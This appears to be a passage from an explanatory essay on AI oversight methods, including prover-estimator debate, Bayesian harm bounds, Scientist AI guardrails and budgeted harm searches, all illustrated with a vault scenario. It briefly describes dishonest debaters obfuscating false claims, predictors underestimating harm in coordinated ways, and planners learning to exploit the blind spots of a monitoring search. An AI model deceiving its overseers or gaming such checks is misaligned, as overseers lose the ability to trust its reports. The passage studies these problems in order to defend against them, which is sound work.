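This works if the challenger knows which part of an argument to dispute. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that one part must be wrong, but neither debater can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem, called obfuscated arguments, with a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. Both debaters can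 run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so both know that one of these claims is false. But to prove it, the challenger has to pick the right interval, then the right part of that interval, and so on until it finds a factor, and no efficient way to do this is known.

The problem also occurs outside number puzzles. It arose spontaneously in earlier experiments where people debated physics questions. Honest arguments can also be long and hard to check, so the judge can't simply distrust complicated ones. In the vault example, a debater might claim that each of a plan's 1,000 parts will last until morning. The challenger may have seen enough similar plans to be confident that something will break, without knowing what.

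Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, only gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then chooses which claim to pursue and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it is rewarded in proportion to the size of the estimator's error.

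Suppose one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error is about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't locate either.

The paper proves two main results. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims correctly and its argument is stable. An estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the argument is obfuscated or unstable.

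Stability means that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most

ρ × ε

where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If three locks must all hold to keep the diamond safe, ρ is 3. If any two of the three are enough, ρ is only 1.5, because a theft then requires two failures at once. If 1,000 parts must all hold, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each part is enough to put the whole conclusion in doubt.

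The method therefore rejects some plans that are safe but fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't distinguish them from unsafe plans with equally fragile arguments. An owner who wants redundant safeguards may not mind. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that affected the main theorem in an earlier preprint.

The bound on the estimator's computation rises quickly with the number of claims in each step. For q claims, it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. A plan with 1,000 parts would need several levels of small steps, and the reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover can shrink with each level.

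Debate has one clear advantage over the limited guarantee. The prover has to support the claim that the diamond is safe all night, so a plan can be rejected even if nobody has worked out how the theft would happen. But debate's guarantee is about averages over the questions used in training, and it is relative to what the debaters can compute. Suppose that 5% of plans like tonight's end in a theft, that tonight's is one of them, and that neither debater can tell which ones they are. The estimator will put the chance of safety at 95%, which is right for such plans on average, and the prover won't be able to show that it is wrong for tonight's.

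### Estimating the probability of harm

An honest estimate of a 5% chance of harm may be enough for the owner to reject the plan. Some researchers want a system that estimates the probability of harm for every action and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

One programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks each action against both. In the vault, the specification might require that the diamond still be there at 08:00. A verifier that required a proof would catch the late theft, because any proof that the bolts stay shut would fail at 22:10. The guarantee would cover whatever the specification covers, as long as the model of the world is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe the programme in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* and say that whether anyone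 can carry it out is still an open question.

Their own work deals with uncertainty about the model. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a harm that only this person foresees. Suppose the evidence about the people below the vault is less clear than before, and allows three theories:

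| Theory | Weight on the evidence | Chance of losing the diamond | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are electricians | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| They are thieves waiting for the bolts to open | 25% | 60% | **0.150** |
| They are thieves with a key | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The weighted average is about 20%. Bengio and colleagues' more cautious rule picks the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses its estimate, 60%. They prove that with enough independent observations, the true chance of harm will not be higher than this figure.

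Real observations are rarely independent, so the paper also proves a bound that doesn't assume independence. The method ranks the theories by weight, keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it, and uses the highest estimate among those kept. If α is 0.1, this keeps the first two theories and gives 60%. If α is 0.01, it keeps all three and gives 90%. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's weight before any evidence. Both results therefore require the true theory to be on the list from the start.

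Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too large. With a very low α, the system rejected almost every action, so it rarely exploded but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and exploded often. Even a correct risk estimate is not enough if the threshold is too high, because a 10% risk for each action gives about a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 actions.

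These results don't supply the missing inference in the late theft case. The facts about the bolts, the battery and the thieves are not in doubt there, so one theory has nearly all the weight, and the difficulty is working out what it implies. If the table gives a 1% chance of loss because nobody has added 20 minutes to 21:50, being cautious about which theory is true will not correct that figure. Bengio and colleagues list approximation errors and the amount of computation required among their open problems.

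A later design, Scientist AI, comes closer to drawing the conclusion. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a plain-language statement is true. Its training data separates "somebody claimed this" from "this is so", to stop the predictor from just imitating what people say. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question. For the vault, it might propose "The battery is empty at 22:10". The predictor estimates the probability of that statement and uses it to estimate the chance of a theft.

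A guardrail queries the predictor about harm before each action. It blocks the action if harm is too much more likely than it would be if the system did nothing. The owner no longer has to suspect the bolts, but somebody still has to define harm.

The design might stop the late theft even if the Explainer never mentions the battery. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computation, the predictor will rarely be confident when the evidence doesn't justify it. A predictor that hasn't worked out what happens at 22:10 should then give the theft a moderate probability, perhaps 30%, which could be enough to block the plan. Detecting that a question is unsettled is easier than settling it, but the argument describes what happens as computation grows. It doesn't guarantee that a particular predictor will detect tonight that it has missed something.

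The paper's main safety theorem addresses a different danger, a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way over many questions. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented. The argument that both quantities are small rests mainly on how rare such coordination should be and on never rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers.

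Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out honest mistakes that result from too little data or computation, and the late theft is a mistake of this kind. They also don't assume that the predictor deduces everything it could. They say they have solved only part of ELK, because the network may have beliefs that it can't express in words. Friedl and colleagues note that their results, including the one about training a simulator by accident, also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Separating claims from facts is an attempt to remove the indifference that the simulator result depends on.

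*AI Safety* (2026) proposes using such a predictor as one layer among several. Before a system installs a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and a separate layer would compare these with fixed thresholds. Both layers would also be subject to independent verification and operational controls. This design could help with inferences the predictor misses, but only if another layer makes them.

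### A lock that nobody can check

More computation improves every one of these methods, but no amount of it would cover everything. A small change to the vault shows why.

Suppose a screen on the vault door displays a 2,048-bit number (617 digits) that is the product of two primes of similar size. The code that opens the door is the last six digits of the smaller prime. A thief arrives with a six-digit code. That code and the number on the screen fully determine whether the door will open, and the predictor represents both.

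But no known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in practical time, though a large enough quantum computer could, and nobody knows how to get those six digits without the factors. If the door needed the whole factor rather than just its last six digits, the predictor could check the thief's code with a single division. A small change to a case can therefore determine whether a harm is easy or infeasible to check.

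The company that made the lock has no such difficulty, because it chose the two primes and multiplied them, which takes a fraction of a second. It has always known the code, and if the thief bought the code from an employee, he knows it too. The theft follows from what the predictor represents and is obvious to the company and the thief, but the predictor could not report it even if it were completely honest.

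A longer forecast doesn't remove the difficulty, because the predictor can't tell whether to show the door opening, and past nights with other numbers don't help. Debate doesn't remove it either, because neither side can do better than give a probability. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would put the chance that the code fits at exactly 0 or 1, because arithmetic determines the answer, but no real system could match it. The search for harms fails even with only one pair of facts to combine, so a search budget has to count steps of reasoning as well as combinations.

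The owner can still make a sensible decision. The last six digits of a large prime can't end in an even digit or 5, which leaves 400,000 possibilities, so a random pick from these would have about a 1 in 400,000 chance of working. But a thief who paid the lock company's engineer $50,000 for six digits probably has the right ones. Ordinary evidence about the thief gives a useful estimate even though the deduction is impossible, and adding a second lock would make the answer matter less.

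For some kinds of question, no general method exists, however much time is available. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. If a door opens when a certain program stops, there may be no way to learn in advance whether the door will open.

### A stated budget of inference

No method can find every harm that follows from the predictor's facts, but the owner can reasonably require the system to report every harm that a stated amount of inference would find. The developers then have to specify the list of harms, the facts the search starts from, the procedure it follows and the number of steps it may take.

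The promise has to specify a fixed procedure. If it covered every harm that some procedure could find within the budget, it would include the lock case, which nobody can solve. This is because a short program with the lock's prime factor written into it would check the thief's code in one step. If the fixed procedure doesn't contain the factor, the promise doesn't cover the lock case, and the owner can see that.

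A program that works backwards from the loss of the diamond can find the late theft with four questions and one addition, so almost any serious budget would cover it. If the program instead had 1,000 facts and tried sets of three in no particular order, a budget of a million combinations might not be enough. Two developers who promise the same number of steps could therefore offer very different protection.

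This promise can be tested, unlike a promise to find everything. Testers can plant known harms in 100 plans and count how many the search finds. If it finds 95 of the harms that take two facts to work out and 40 of those that take four, the owner learns where the search becomes unreliable. The search may find a smaller share of real harms, because testers can only plant harms like the ones they can think of.

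How large the budget should be depends partly on cost, which the negligence test for precautions weighs. It also depends on who else is studying the vault. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's computing power has to keep up with the prover's. By the same reasoning, a three-minute search may be enough to anticipate an accident such as a flat battery, but not a break-in by thieves who have spent a month looking for a weakness.

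As with the owner's reports, a planner trained on the results of the search may learn what the search misses. If the search always stops at sets of three, the planner may come to favour plans whose harms need four facts. The owner could remove that incentive by keeping a deeper search out of training and running it only on the final shortlist. With 1,000 facts, one machine would take about 500 days to check every set of four for the 1,039 plans, so the owner would have to use many machines, search backwards or shorten the list.
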